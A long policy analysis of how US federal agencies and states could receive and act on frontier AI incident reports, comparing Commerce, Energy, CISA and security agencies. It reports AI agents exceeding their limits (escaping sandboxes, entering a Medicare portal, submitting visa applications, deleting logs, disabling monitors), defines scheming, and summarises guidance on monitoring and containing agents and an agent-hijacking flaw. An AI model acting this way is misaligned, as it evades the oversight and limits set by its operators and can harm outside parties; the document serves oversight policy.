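Expertise is a better reason to centralize oversight than paperwork, which is a modest burden so far because a company could send California and New York the same document. If a foreign intelligence service steals a model's weights, the people who might know which service did it and what it plans to do next work for the federal government. A state emergency office could do little except forward the report. Few people can investigate a misbehaving AI agent, and it would also be wasteful for several states to compete for them.

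Security is another reason to limit the number of copies of an incident report. A report may describe a flaw that other companies haven't yet fixed, and attackers could obtain it by breaking into any system that stores a copy.

Some members of Congress find these reasons convincing even after the summer's incidents. In 2024, eight California representatives urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, an earlier and tougher state bill. Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local this year that they didn't regret doing so, and Khanna said that regulation belonged at the federal level. California's own legislature also accepts part of the reasoning, since SB 53 preempts city and county rules on frontier models.

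### Keeping the state duties

The most obvious objection to preemption is that nothing yet exists to replace the state duties. If Congress overrode the states on the day it passed a bill, and the new federal office needed a year to hire staff and write rules, companies could have no reporting duty for that year. Congress could avoid this gap by delaying preemption until the federal office is taking reports.

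Opponents of preemption also want someone outside the federal government to hold the incident reports. A Commerce Department office that received them would answer to the president, and an administration close to a developer might not act on that developer's reports. State attorneys general don't answer to the president. They can be partisan too, but a company would find it hard to persuade three of them and the White House to ignore the same incident.

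State laws also allow experimentation, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that California's experience can give federal lawmakers evidence. This has already happened to some extent, since FRONTIER borrowed its list of incidents from California. California's experience in August also showed Congress what happens when a definition covers an incident only after someone is hurt. A national law that froze the rules in 2025 would probably have kept that mistake in place.

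This argument does not show that the state systems work well. The only one in force did not require a report of the year's best-known incident, and the other two haven't started. Preemption would mostly take away the states' ability to improve and enforce their laws. That ability has some value because state legislatures have moved faster than Congress on this subject, but no state incident report is yet known to have prevented a disaster.

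### One filing for several governments

California and New York have already written a partial solution into their laws. In California it works in four steps:

1. Cal OES finds a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter, and designates it by regulation.
2. A developer declares that it will follow the federal standard instead.
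3. As long as it does so, California treats it as complying with the state's reporting duty.
4. If it falls short of the federal standard, it violates California law.

The last step makes the state a second enforcer of the federal rule. If FRONTIER's July duty became law without preempting the states, it would almost certainly qualify, and a large developer that missed the federal deadline could then face enforcement by both California's Attorney General and the Commerce Department. Because guidance documents also qualify under the clause, a voluntary federal standard could become binding on a company that opted into it. Brookings suggests that the EU AI Act could count as a comparable standard, but the statute refers only to federal ones.

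The clause has one serious flaw, which is that a federal rule can qualify without requiring any reports to be sent to California. If every developer chose the federal route, Cal OES might receive no reports from them, and its annual summary would cover little beyond reports from the public. Congress could fix this by having the federal recipient copy each report to the states whose laws cover the developer, on the same day and under the same confidentiality rules. Companies would file only once, but the extra copies would bring back some of the security risk. The federal agency could withhold technical details that a state didn't need.

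This would work best with a federal law that sets a minimum and lets states require more, which Newsom has asked Congress for and Trahan's revision roughly does. Such a law must still define when a state rule is stronger. California allows 15 days for a report, while FRONTIER's July text allowed three, so California's deadline is weaker. But California also requires an annual public summary, which a federal law might not. If a court compared the two laws as a whole, a company could argue that California's was weaker overall and that its summary requirement was therefore preempted. Congress should require courts to compare each duty separately, so that the federal deadline would apply in California and the state's summary requirement would remain in force.

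## The Commerce and Energy departments

If Congress creates a federal reporting duty, it has to choose a department to administer it. The leading House bills would assign it to the Commerce Department. In the Senate, Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, prefer the Energy Department. Neither department has supervised AI developers before, so the choice depends partly on which department's gaps would be easier to fill.

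### FRONTIER from June to November

The FRONTIER bill began as part of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, the discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan wrote in June. The draft also covered workforce data, cybersecurity and AI research, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The draft gave much of the work on frontier models to CAISI, the Commerce testing center now known as CAISSI.

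The Biden administration set up the center without a statute, and a Commerce Secretary could probably close it almost as easily. The draft would have reduced that risk by establishing the center in law, as *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, explains. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* traces this idea to an older bipartisan bill.

On July 23, the two sponsors, joined by two more Republicans and two more Democrats, introduced the frontier part alone as H.R. 9925. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he also saw flaws. The new text didn't mention CAISI and gave nearly all of the center's work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post it created in one line of the definitions.

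*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the online forum LessWrong, examines that line. The President nominates every other under secretary at Commerce and the Senate confirms them, but the Secretary of Commerce would have appointed this one. The critique suggests an innocent explanation, which is that the June draft let the Secretary appoint CAISI's director and the sponsors may have changed the job's title without changing how it is filled. Congress can lawfully let a department head appoint lower-ranking officials, but this still seems a strange way to fill one of the most powerful jobs in AI regulation, because nobody outside the administration could question the candidate.

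Trahan's November 19 revision would fix this by creating an Office of AI Security under a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary. An assistant secretary ranks below an under secretary, but that may not matter much, because assistant secretaries have long run another Commerce agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration. Delay is a bigger drawback, since confirmation often takes months and a temporary official might have to write the first rules. Confirmation also would not stop the President from dismissing the official.

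### Six months to build a regulator

The July text divides power among three federal officials. The Under Secretary writes the rules, receives incident reports and licenses the outside organizations that assess the largest developers. The Secretary of Commerce can issue emergency orders. The US Attorney General seeks penalties in court, so Commerce would not need many trial lawyers.

State attorneys general could also opt in to receive incident reports and enforce the bill, according to the summary from Representative Trahan's office. They would be a useful check if Commerce ignored a report. The July text would still have stopped states from writing their own reporting rules.

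The Under Secretary would have 180 days from the bill's signing to finish three sets of rules on developers' safety frameworks, the licensing of outside assessors, and the changes to a model or framework that trigger new disclosures. Federal law generally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to the important ones. A 60-day comment period would leave about four months to find an Under Secretary, hire the staff, write the proposals and revise them.

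The reporting channel has the same 180-day deadline, according to the LessWrong critique. Detailed rules on the format of reports could come much later or never, because the July text only permits the Under Secretary to write them, and an overworked office would naturally write the required rules first. Congress could avoid this risk by requiring the incident-report rules too, and by including a basic reporting form in the bill so that companies could start filing at once.

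The office would also need money. The June draft authorized $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal year 2027 through 2029 and let the center pay technical experts more than the ordinary federal scale allows. The July text has neither provision, and the critique describes its power to charge fees as extremely limited. An authorization only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money in a separate appropriations law, but the June draft at least gave appropriators a figure to start from.

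The authority over pay may matter more than the $100 million. The ordinary federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year, and frontier developers pay experienced researchers several times that. Employing 100 specialists at $400,000 each, including overheads, would cost $40 million, well within the June draft's budget. An office with the same budget but ordinary federal salaries would have trouble filling the jobs.

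### Should CAISSI be the regulator?

CAISI is the obvious source of technical staff in Commerce. In September 2025, OpenAI said the center had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking agents could take control of a session, and the attack worked about half the time in tests. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Few other government offices could have found them, and a company that distrusted the center would not have given it the access it needed to look for them.

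The center is small for the job, though. Congress allotted it up to $10 million in 2024, while Britain had started its own institute the year before with £100 million. The LessWrong critique describes CAISI as sidelined and under-resourced, and points to the recent departures of Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher. It predicts that a new office would also lack money and staff, and would have to start from nothing.

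Some members of the House want to rebuild the center. The House Science Committee approved a bill from Obernolte on June 25 that would establish the center in law and authorize funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). H.R. 9363 (House Science Committee, 2026) would give the Secretary 60 days to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation. Two bills that Obernolte sponsored could therefore create a statutory testing center and a separate regulator in the same department.

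CAISI's inability to fine companies might be a good thing. OpenAI let CAISI test its agent voluntarily, knowing that the center could not fine it. If the center gained that power, the company's lawyers would want to approve what CAISI saw. NIST, the institute that houses CAISI, has avoided this problem in another field. Since 2002 it has had the power to investigate building collapses and subpoena evidence. Congress barred the use of NIST's reports in lawsuits for damages, and NIST can only recommend changes to building codes. State and local governments decide whether to adopt them.

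Congress could copy this arrangement for AI, with CAISSI finding causes and the new office giving orders, but it would have to require much faster investigations. NIST's investigation of the 2021 condominium collapse in Surfside, Florida, took more than four years. A frontier model becomes obsolete much sooner, and by then the developer may have trained several successors with the same fault. The new office would also need a legal right to borrow CAISSI's staff, because the July text doesn't connect the two.

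### Moran's bill and the SAFE AI outline

Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would also give authority to Commerce, but with fewer duties, mainly designating models and receiving reports. The department would have to consult developers, academics, cybersecurity experts and national security officials when setting the thresholds, according to *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from the Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran. The release does not describe a new office, so the Secretary would probably have to choose among CAISSI, the Bureau of Industry and Security and a new team.

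In the same release, Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, praises the bill for working "without dictating how companies innovate." That helps explain why Commerce appeals to Republicans who want the government to know about dangerous models but dislike regulation, and why people who want a tougher regulator are uneasy about the department.

A third proposal, SAFE AI, from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, would also give Commerce a role. So far they have published only an outline, announced on November 19 in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). An outline can attract supporters before anyone has to argue about exact wording, but the wording matters. In FRONTIER, a single line in the definitions determined who would pick the country's main AI regulator.

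Moran and Beyer also became co-chairs of a new AI safety caucus that day, along with Representative George Whitesides. Seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans, according to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026). The caucus gives sponsors of competing Commerce bills a place to combine them. This would make sense because Moran's bill has the fuller incident reports, while FRONTIER has the audits and the emergency power.

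### Promoting an industry and policing it

The most serious objection to giving Commerce this authority is that its job is to help American companies sell their products. Under its founding law, it has a duty to "foster, promote, and develop the foreign and domestic commerce" of the country. In 2025, President Trump ordered it to start a program to promote exports of American AI. A Commerce official who suspended a leading model would be hurting a product that colleagues were trying to sell abroad.

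The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission is a cautionary example because it both promoted nuclear energy and regulated its safety, and critics argued that it usually put promotion first. In 1974 Congress split the commission, giving safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to an agency that soon became part of the Energy Department.

The Commerce Department regulates some industries. Its fisheries service sets and enforces catch limits. Its Bureau of Industry and Security has its own investigators, and in 2023 it imposed a $300 million penalty on Seagate for selling hard drives to Huawei in breach of export controls. The department can evidently punish a large technology company, at least when Congress has given it a clear rule to enforce.

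The Bureau of Industry and Security has less experience with frontier developers. In September 2024 it proposed requiring them to report every quarter on their largest training runs, their security and their safety tests, but it never finished the rule. The plan was easier to abandon than a requirement set by statute, because it stemmed from an executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

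*US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that Commerce took a more forceful step in June 2026, telling Anthropic that it would need export licenses for its Mythos and Fable models after researchers found ways around their safeguards. If that is right, the department was willing to act quickly against a leading developer but had to use a tool designed for something else. Export controls can limit who receives a model, including foreign nationals inside the United States, but they don't require the developer to report an escape or repair the fault behind it.

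Commerce also answers to the President. Lawmakers used to limit presidential control by creating an independent commission whose members the President could not freely dismiss. That option is much weaker now because the Supreme Court ended removal protections for agency officials in June 2026. More practical safeguards would be sending copies of reports to state prosecutors, as FRONTIER's July text allows, and requiring the office to publish how many reports it received and how many it investigated.

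### The Energy Department's evaluation program

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, in September 2025. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a compulsory testing program for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 calculations, the same threshold as FRONTIER's. The program would work as follows:

1. A developer must take part and, on request, give the department its model's code, training data, weights and details of how it trained the model.
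2. The department tests the model, including with red-teamers and in classified settings.
3. The developer receives a formal report on the risks that the testers found.
4. A developer that doesn't comply may not release the model, and it faces a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

By comparison, FRONTIER's ordinary penalty is at most $1 million a day. However, the Senate bill doesn't require a model to pass the tests, so a company that cooperated fully could release a model with alarming results unless another law prohibited it.

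The testers would gather data on the likelihood of an "adverse AI incident". The bill's definition covers loss of control, the risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist group turns a system into a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure, and scheming, in which a system deceives its operators about its abilities or aims. It includes attempts as well as completed events. Unlike the state laws and FRONTIER, it also includes significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets.

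S. 2938 defines incidents so that testers know what to look for, whereas California and FRONTIER define them so that companies know when to report. The bill sets no deadline for reporting actual incidents. If an agent escaped a week after the tests ended, the department could demand information, but only once it had learned of the escape. Congress would have to add a reporting duty before the program could serve as an incident reporting system.

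The labor-market clause also fits the Energy Department badly, though the rest of the definition suits it much better. A weapons laboratory can measure whether a model helps someone design a bomb, but it has no special knowledge of whether AI is severely harming the job market for accountants.

The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The department would send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days and update it every year. Under the bill, the department would consider options as drastic as nationalization if artificial superintelligence seems likely.

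### What Energy would bring

Energy's main asset is its 17 national laboratories, which have supercomputers, physicists, biologists and cybersecurity specialists. Contractors run nearly all of the laboratories and set salaries outside the ordinary federal scale, which avoids part of the hiring problem that Commerce would face. Energy's budget is around $50 billion a year, roughly half of it for nuclear security. NIST's entire budget is little more than $1 billion.

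The Energy Department can also handle subjects that CAISSI can't easily discuss. Under American law, information about nuclear weapons design can be classified from the moment it exists, even when a chatbot produces it. A tester without the right clearance couldn't check whether the model's answer would work. The department's nuclear security agency began testing Anthropic's Claude for dangerous nuclear knowledge in 2024, so it already has experience with this work.

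The Energy Department has more experience with incident reports than its supporters usually mention. Electric utilities must report the most serious disruptions to it within an hour and many others within six hours, far sooner than FRONTIER's 72-hour deadline. The department's own contractors must also report near misses. Under one test, an event counts as a near miss if only one barrier kept it from becoming reportable. A similar rule for AI would cover near misses in which the developer's last safeguard held, which Moran's lucky-escape category leaves out.

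However, most of this experience comes from supervising utilities and the department's own contractors. The Energy Department can cancel a laboratory contractor's contract or cut its fee, but it has no similar power over an AI company. It also regulates some private manufacturers, for example by setting efficiency standards for refrigerators, but that work is poor preparation for questioning an engineer about why an AI agent deleted its logs.

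Energy also has the conflict of interest that critics see at Commerce. It descends from the half of the Atomic Energy Commission that promoted nuclear technology. Since November 2025 it has run the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up science with AI. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are among the companies that have signed agreements to collaborate on the program. Energy has also offered federal land for AI data centers. If a developer's model were involved in a safety incident, Energy might be investigating a partner whose systems its scientists relied on.

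Energy may be the safest civilian department to hold a frontier model's weights, but hackers still got into some systems at its nuclear security agency in July 2025 through a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software. Every additional copy of the weights is another target. Classified results also can't be shared with most of the people who need them, such as engineers without clearances at a smaller developer. For an ordinary sandbox flaw, Commerce could send out an alert.

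### Dividing the work

Congress could divide the work among departments. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute set up a task force on national security testing that included ten of Energy's laboratories as well as defense, homeland security and health agencies. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a more formal partnership, in which NIST, Energy's laboratories and several security and health agencies would have six months to agree on hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires.

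The template is the Energy Department's system for classifying nuclear facilities by how far they could cause significant harm. Category 1 facilities could cause it beyond the site, Category 2 across the site, and Category 3 only near the material. A similar scale for AI models would help with incident reports, because officials could treat an escape by a Category 1 model as urgent before they knew what it had done. But a nuclear facility's category depends largely on how much radioactive material it holds, which someone can weigh. An AI model can become more dangerous when a customer gives it better tools, so its category could change without any further training.

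Commerce looks like the better place to receive reports. Assessing a report that an agent has left its sandbox requires people who understand AI agents and can reach the developer's engineers quickly, and CAISI has at least some of that capacity. Energy should take over the technical assessment when the model may have helped with a nuclear weapon, and perhaps with a biological one. The law would have to give Commerce a right to get help from Energy's laboratories within hours, because a request that went through two cabinet secretaries could take weeks.

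This judgment depends on funding. A Commerce office with no budget and ordinary federal salaries would probably do worse than an Energy program backed by its laboratories, even if Energy had to learn about software companies from scratch. The June draft came closer to solving the funding problem than the July bill did.

### Where the bills stand

Congress has not passed any of these proposals.

| Proposal | Who would run it | Progress by December 2026 |
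|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, July text (H.R. 9925) | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Introduced July 23 and sent to two House committees |
| FRONTIER, Trahan's revision | Office of AI Security in Commerce | Summary released November 19 |
| Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act | Secretary of Commerce | Introduced June 25 |
| SAFE AI | Commerce | Outline released November 19 |
| H.R. 9363 | Center for AI Security and Innovation in Commerce | Approved by the House Science Committee in June |
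| S. 2938 | Energy | Introduced September 2025 |

The sponsors have pushed for faster action. Kelley reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up FRONTIER in September. On September 16, Trahan and Beyer led a bipartisan group that urged House leaders to act immediately, according to a release from Trahan's office, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). That same month, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill.

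Any bill that hasn't become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, which should help Trahan and Beyer, but President Trump would still have to sign a bill or Congress would have to override his veto.

Congress can ask about incidents without a new law. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises AI companies to prepare for inquiries early in the new Congress and to check their document-retention policies. A committee with subpoena power could demand logs that no federal agency yet has a clear right to receive, but it would rely mostly on news reports to choose which incidents to pursue.

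## Homeland security, intelligence and defense agencies

The government's security agencies have already begun to oversee AI incidents while the Commerce and Energy bills are pending in Congress. CISA and the NSA helped write the October guidance. A Department of War official is designing the process developers will use to report incidents, and the Director of National Intelligence leads the White House task force that gave him the job. These agencies have long experience handling secrets and emergencies, but so far they have relied on asking developers to report incidents, because Congress hasn't given them the power to require it.

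### CISA's work with companies

CISA, the cybersecurity agency in the Department of Homeland Security, runs a 24-hour operations center that a bank or power company can call when hackers get into its network. It can order civilian federal agencies to fix a security flaw, but it can only advise most private companies.

CISA began rehearsing for AI incidents in 2024. More than 50 specialists from government and industry met for the first exercise at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, SecurityWeek reported. In a second exercise, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators tested a draft playbook for working together, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. CISA published the playbook in January 2025. It explains what information is useful for companies to share during an AI security incident and how CISA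 will use it, but sharing is voluntary.

The first exercise dealt with incidents that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or of systems connected to it. That description covers a hacked model, but it is a poor fit for a model that sends a stranger a false message, because the message compromises no computer system. CISA also lost about a third of its staff in 2025, so it would have trouble overseeing AI developers without more funding.

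### CIRCIA as a template

CISA should eventually receive compulsory reports too, under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which became law in March 2022. Once its requirements take effect, companies in fields such as energy, banking and health care will have to report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

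Several of its provisions would improve the AI bills:

- A company must preserve the relevant data and keep updating its report until the incident is over.
- If a company stays silent, CISA can ask it for information. After 72 hours without an adequate answer, CISA can issue a subpoena, which the Justice Department can enforce in court.
- Nobody may use the report as evidence in court, but a company that answers only under subpoena loses much of the law's protection.
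- Any other federal agency that receives a cyber incident report must pass it to CISA within 24 hours. A company can file just once if the other agency's requirements are similar enough and the two agencies have an agreement.

Representative Moran's AI bill has much the same evidence clause, including the phrase "sole purpose", but it doesn't copy the penalty for waiting. That penalty gives companies a good reason to report on time.

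CIRCIA's reporting duty has been slow to take effect because it depends on a rule that CISA has to write. The agency proposed one in April 2024 that would cover about 316,000 organizations, but missed its October 2025 deadline to finish it. In late September 2026, four and a half years after Congress created the duty, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) described the law as likely to move forward soon, with key details still uncertain. That delay strengthens the case for writing the basic AI reporting duty into the law itself.

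The proposed rule would probably cover the largest AI developers, since it includes big companies in the information technology sector. They would then have to tell CISA if an outsider stole their model weights. But CIRCIA mainly requires reports from the victims of cyber incidents. If a developer's agent broke into a hospital's network, the hospital might have to report the break-in, but it might not know that the intruder was an AI agent. The developer might find out from its logs, but CIRCIA wouldn't require it to report what its agent did to someone else.

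Congress could fix this by also requiring a report from the company whose system caused the incident. CISA would then have both accounts and could match them, which neither Commerce nor Energy could do without CISA's help. This is probably the best practical argument for including Homeland Security in AI incident reporting, whichever department is in charge.

### Representative Lieu's bill

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a bill in July 2026 that would give Homeland Security a central role and includes a power to shut models down. Lieu co-led the House's AI task force in 2024 with Jay Obernolte, who has since chosen Commerce instead, as have the sponsors of the other leading House bills.

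The Department of Homeland Security has experience regulating private companies. From 2007 it inspected chemical plants that terrorists might attack and made the riskiest ones follow security plans. In May 2021, less than a month after a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the East Coast, the department ordered major pipeline operators to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours. It could act that quickly because Congress had already given one of the department's agencies power over pipeline security, but no equivalent law covers AI developers.

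The chemical program also shows how fragile such authority can be. Congress let the program expire in July 2023, and the inspections stopped. Homeland Security also handles immigration, hurricanes and airport screening, so its leaders may not give an AI office much attention in a year with few AI incidents.

### The White House arrangement

The White House has moved much faster than Congress, mostly through announcements. On September 29 President Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The administration presented an accord with AI companies the same day. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them.

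Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, which commits them to four layers of controls and audits. Stan describes it as a single page with no penalties or timeline, and notes that Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but declined to sign. Trump has called it "morally binding". It might also have a little legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive the public by breaking their promises. But the FTC would have to show that a company had broken a specific promise, which is hard to do with a one-page document.

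Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. According to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), he said its job is to coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs the group. Its other leaders are FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson, Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff.

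Five days later, after Anthropic disclosed that a test model had submitted visa applications to the State Department, the task force told every AI company to report incidents immediately. It also told companies to repair any harm, cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, and add safeguards, and said that "this notification and remediation process is not optional." Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published the full statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*.

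The statement lacked most of what a reporting rule needs. It did not define an incident, name a receiving agency or set a deadline more precise than "immediately". Companies might report every jailbreak if they took it literally, or could decide that almost nothing counted if they didn't want to report. The statement cited the accord, which it called a memorandum of understanding, but applied to all companies, including those that had signed no agreement. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called the statement a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

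Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force adopted a charter at its first formal meeting, on October 15, and put Michael in charge of building a reporting system, which should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, took charge of a working group on the accord. The charter also started a 120-day period, ending on February 12, 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. The task force asked the President's science advisers for a report on risks, including the control of models, but did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

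| Step | Legal force for AI developers | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Order on terminology, September 29 | None; it tells federal agencies which words to use | Agencies have renamed AI offices and use the new term in guidance |
| Accord, September 29 | A voluntary promise, with no penalties of its own | The Justice Department cited it in December |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 4 | No statutory authority or budget | It has met and adopted a charter |
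| Instruction to report, October 9 | No stated penalties | The task force moved toward limiting liability in November |
| Michael's assignment, October 15 | None until the process exists, and then only what another law or a contract adds | He was still working on protocols with the companies in November |
| 120-day period, from October 15 | None; it is the task force's own timetable | Still running |

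The account of Michael's progress comes from Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news summary on a software company's website. The summary also reports that the administration is writing shared industry standards with the companies that signed the accord.

A developer still can't safely ignore the task force, because the administration has other ways to hurt a company. Michael has vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. The government can also stop buying from a company. These threats may well produce reports, but they are a poor substitute for a penalty set by law. A company can't know in advance how it will be punished for a late report, and officials could treat a company they dislike more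 harshly than one they favor.

The Justice Department took a gentler approach on December 3, issuing guidance that creates no new legal obligations but tells companies how prosecutors will judge them (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). If a company detects a problem in time to fix it and reports it to the government, that can support a finding that its safeguards worked. Unplanned behavior by an AI system does not in itself make the company criminally liable, although willful blindness still counts against it. The guidance also cites the accord's statement that companies should have rigorous internal controls and quickly find and fix problems. A prosecutor could therefore ask a company why it ignored a standard that its competitors had publicly accepted.

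### The ten practices, and whom to notify

The day after the task force's first meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA issued their voluntary guidance on incidents during training and testing. gHale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, notes that it is aimed especially at models that companies have not yet released and at those running with reduced safeguards. Its ten practices follow an incident from preparation to public disclosure:

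1. Design technical controls.
2. Prepare the organization and its staff.
3. Monitor for unexpected activity.
4. Check and secure the monitors themselves.
5. Collect, keep and analyze evidence.
6. Limit the damage and shut down the unwanted activity.
7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting the agents.
8. Coordinate with affected parties.
9. Notify the government.
10. Share information publicly.

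To prepare, companies are advised to expect their agents to find and exploit weaknesses often, and to limit the agents' network access to a list of approved destinations where possible. They should pay particular attention to any route by which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored. They should also rehearse their response and build a way to stop agents quickly. Companies are also advised to open a channel for reports from outsiders, because the owner of a system that an agent enters may notice before the developer does.

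For the later stages, Hoefer describes advice to keep logs that nobody can alter without detection, reconstruct what the agents did, look for the root cause and write a report afterward. Much of this advice would fill gaps in the state laws and federal bills if it were compulsory.

A developer that follows the guidance informs the people or organizations affected, the government and the public. Reports to the government go to NIST, the NSA and CISA. That makes some sense, because each has different expertise. NIST's CAISI can study why a model misbehaved, CISA can help the owner of a network that an agent entered, and the NSA can check whether a foreign government was involved. But an engineer in the middle of an emergency should not have to work out which kind of expertise the incident needs. It would be simpler to give companies a single number to call, as the Coast Guard's National Response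 Center does for oil spills, and let officials route the report.

Michael's process could add yet another place to send reports, and its scope is different. Hoefer points out that the task force is interested in breaches, hacks and jailbreaks generally, while the guidance concentrates on agents that cross a boundary without instructions. If a customer used a jailbreak to get help with a cyberattack, Michael's office would want to know, but the event would not be a control incident.

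Even the agencies behind the guidance describe its scope inconsistently. A press release from NSA (2026) says that control incidents involve "real-world impacts", but the guidance also covers incidents that affect nobody outside the company. A company that had read only the press release might conclude that it need not report an agent that disabled its monitors inside a laboratory and did nothing else.

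NIST held a workshop on incident management in May with more than 400 participants. Its report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), came out in November and leaves some basic questions for future work, including how to share incident information and who is responsible for what among developers, the companies that deploy their models, and users.

The government's guidance is voluntary, but it may matter in court. If a company's agent hurts someone, the victim's lawyer could ask why the company hadn't followed it. That gives careful companies a reason to adopt the guidance, but it has little effect on a company that expects nobody to find out.

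### Reporting by defense contractors

Another proposal would create an AI incident reporting program for defense contractors. The Pentagon can require reporting as a condition of its contracts, so it doesn't need general authority over the industry. It already does this for cyber incidents. Contractors that handle sensitive defense information must report a compromise within 72 hours of discovering it, keep copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days, and give the department access for forensic analysis if it asks. They must pass the same duties on to subcontractors that handle the information.

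The 90-day rule would be especially valuable for AI because many of the state laws and bills do nothing to preserve an agent's logs. But like CIRCIA, the existing duty covers only compromises by outsiders, so a program for AI would have to add incidents that begin with a contractor's own agents.

The effect of such a program would depend on whether contracts require reporting and which models the requirement covers. If it applied only to models that the Pentagon uses, a developer wouldn't have to report that an unreleased model had escaped from a test, even if the next military version would be built from that model. A developer with no defense contracts would have no duty to report. The program would be a useful addition to a general law but couldn't replace one.

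### What security agencies can do better

Security agencies are well equipped to protect reports of unfixed flaws because they have staff with security clearances, separate networks and years of practice in restricting access to information. They can also tell a developer what a civilian office can't easily find out, such as whether the hackers who stole its model weights work for a foreign government and which company they are likely to attack next.

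These agencies' working practices also suit emergencies. According to Fischer and Presta, after an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, the company waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox. If an agency had a duty officer and a published phone number, a company would be less likely to use a general inbox, although it could still delay its report.

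Ortega designed his national security proposal around this kind of speed. A company would notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency would coordinate emergency containment if necessary, and would then have the authority to obtain the information it needed to find the cause. Containment might require help that only security agencies can give. If stolen weights turned up on a server in a hostile country, the Commerce Department could do very little, but US Cyber Command, the military's unit for operations on computer networks, could try to disrupt the server.

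The White House has already given these agencies some responsibility for AI security. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a June memo directed national security agencies to protect frontier models and the data centers that run them from foreign adversaries. Emergent reports that the NSA also tests models with CAISSI before release, under a voluntary program from the same month. If the NSA is responsible for protecting model weights, it makes sense to notify it when they are stolen.

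The case for giving security agencies authority is much stronger for thefts and attacks than for AI agents that misbehave. Expertise in foreign hackers doesn't help explain why a training method produced a model that deletes logs. CNAS (2025), a Washington defense policy think tank, found that expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies and that the government is trying to catch up. The security agencies compete with Commerce for the same few specialists and must also get them security clearances, which can take months.

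### Secrecy

Classification would make it hard for security agencies to warn other developers, as it would for the Energy Department. The public would be even less likely to learn of an incident, because federal law lets the NSA withhold information about its activities.

The NSA also has a reason to keep some software flaws secret, because it uses them to spy on foreign computers. It reportedly exploited one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before warning the company. By then, a group called the Shadow Brokers had obtained the NSA's tool for exploiting it. The group published the tool in 2017, and attackers soon used it in the WannaCry outbreak, which disrupted hospitals across Britain. A report on a frontier AI agent that broke into a well-defended network could describe several flaws as valuable to the NSA as that one.

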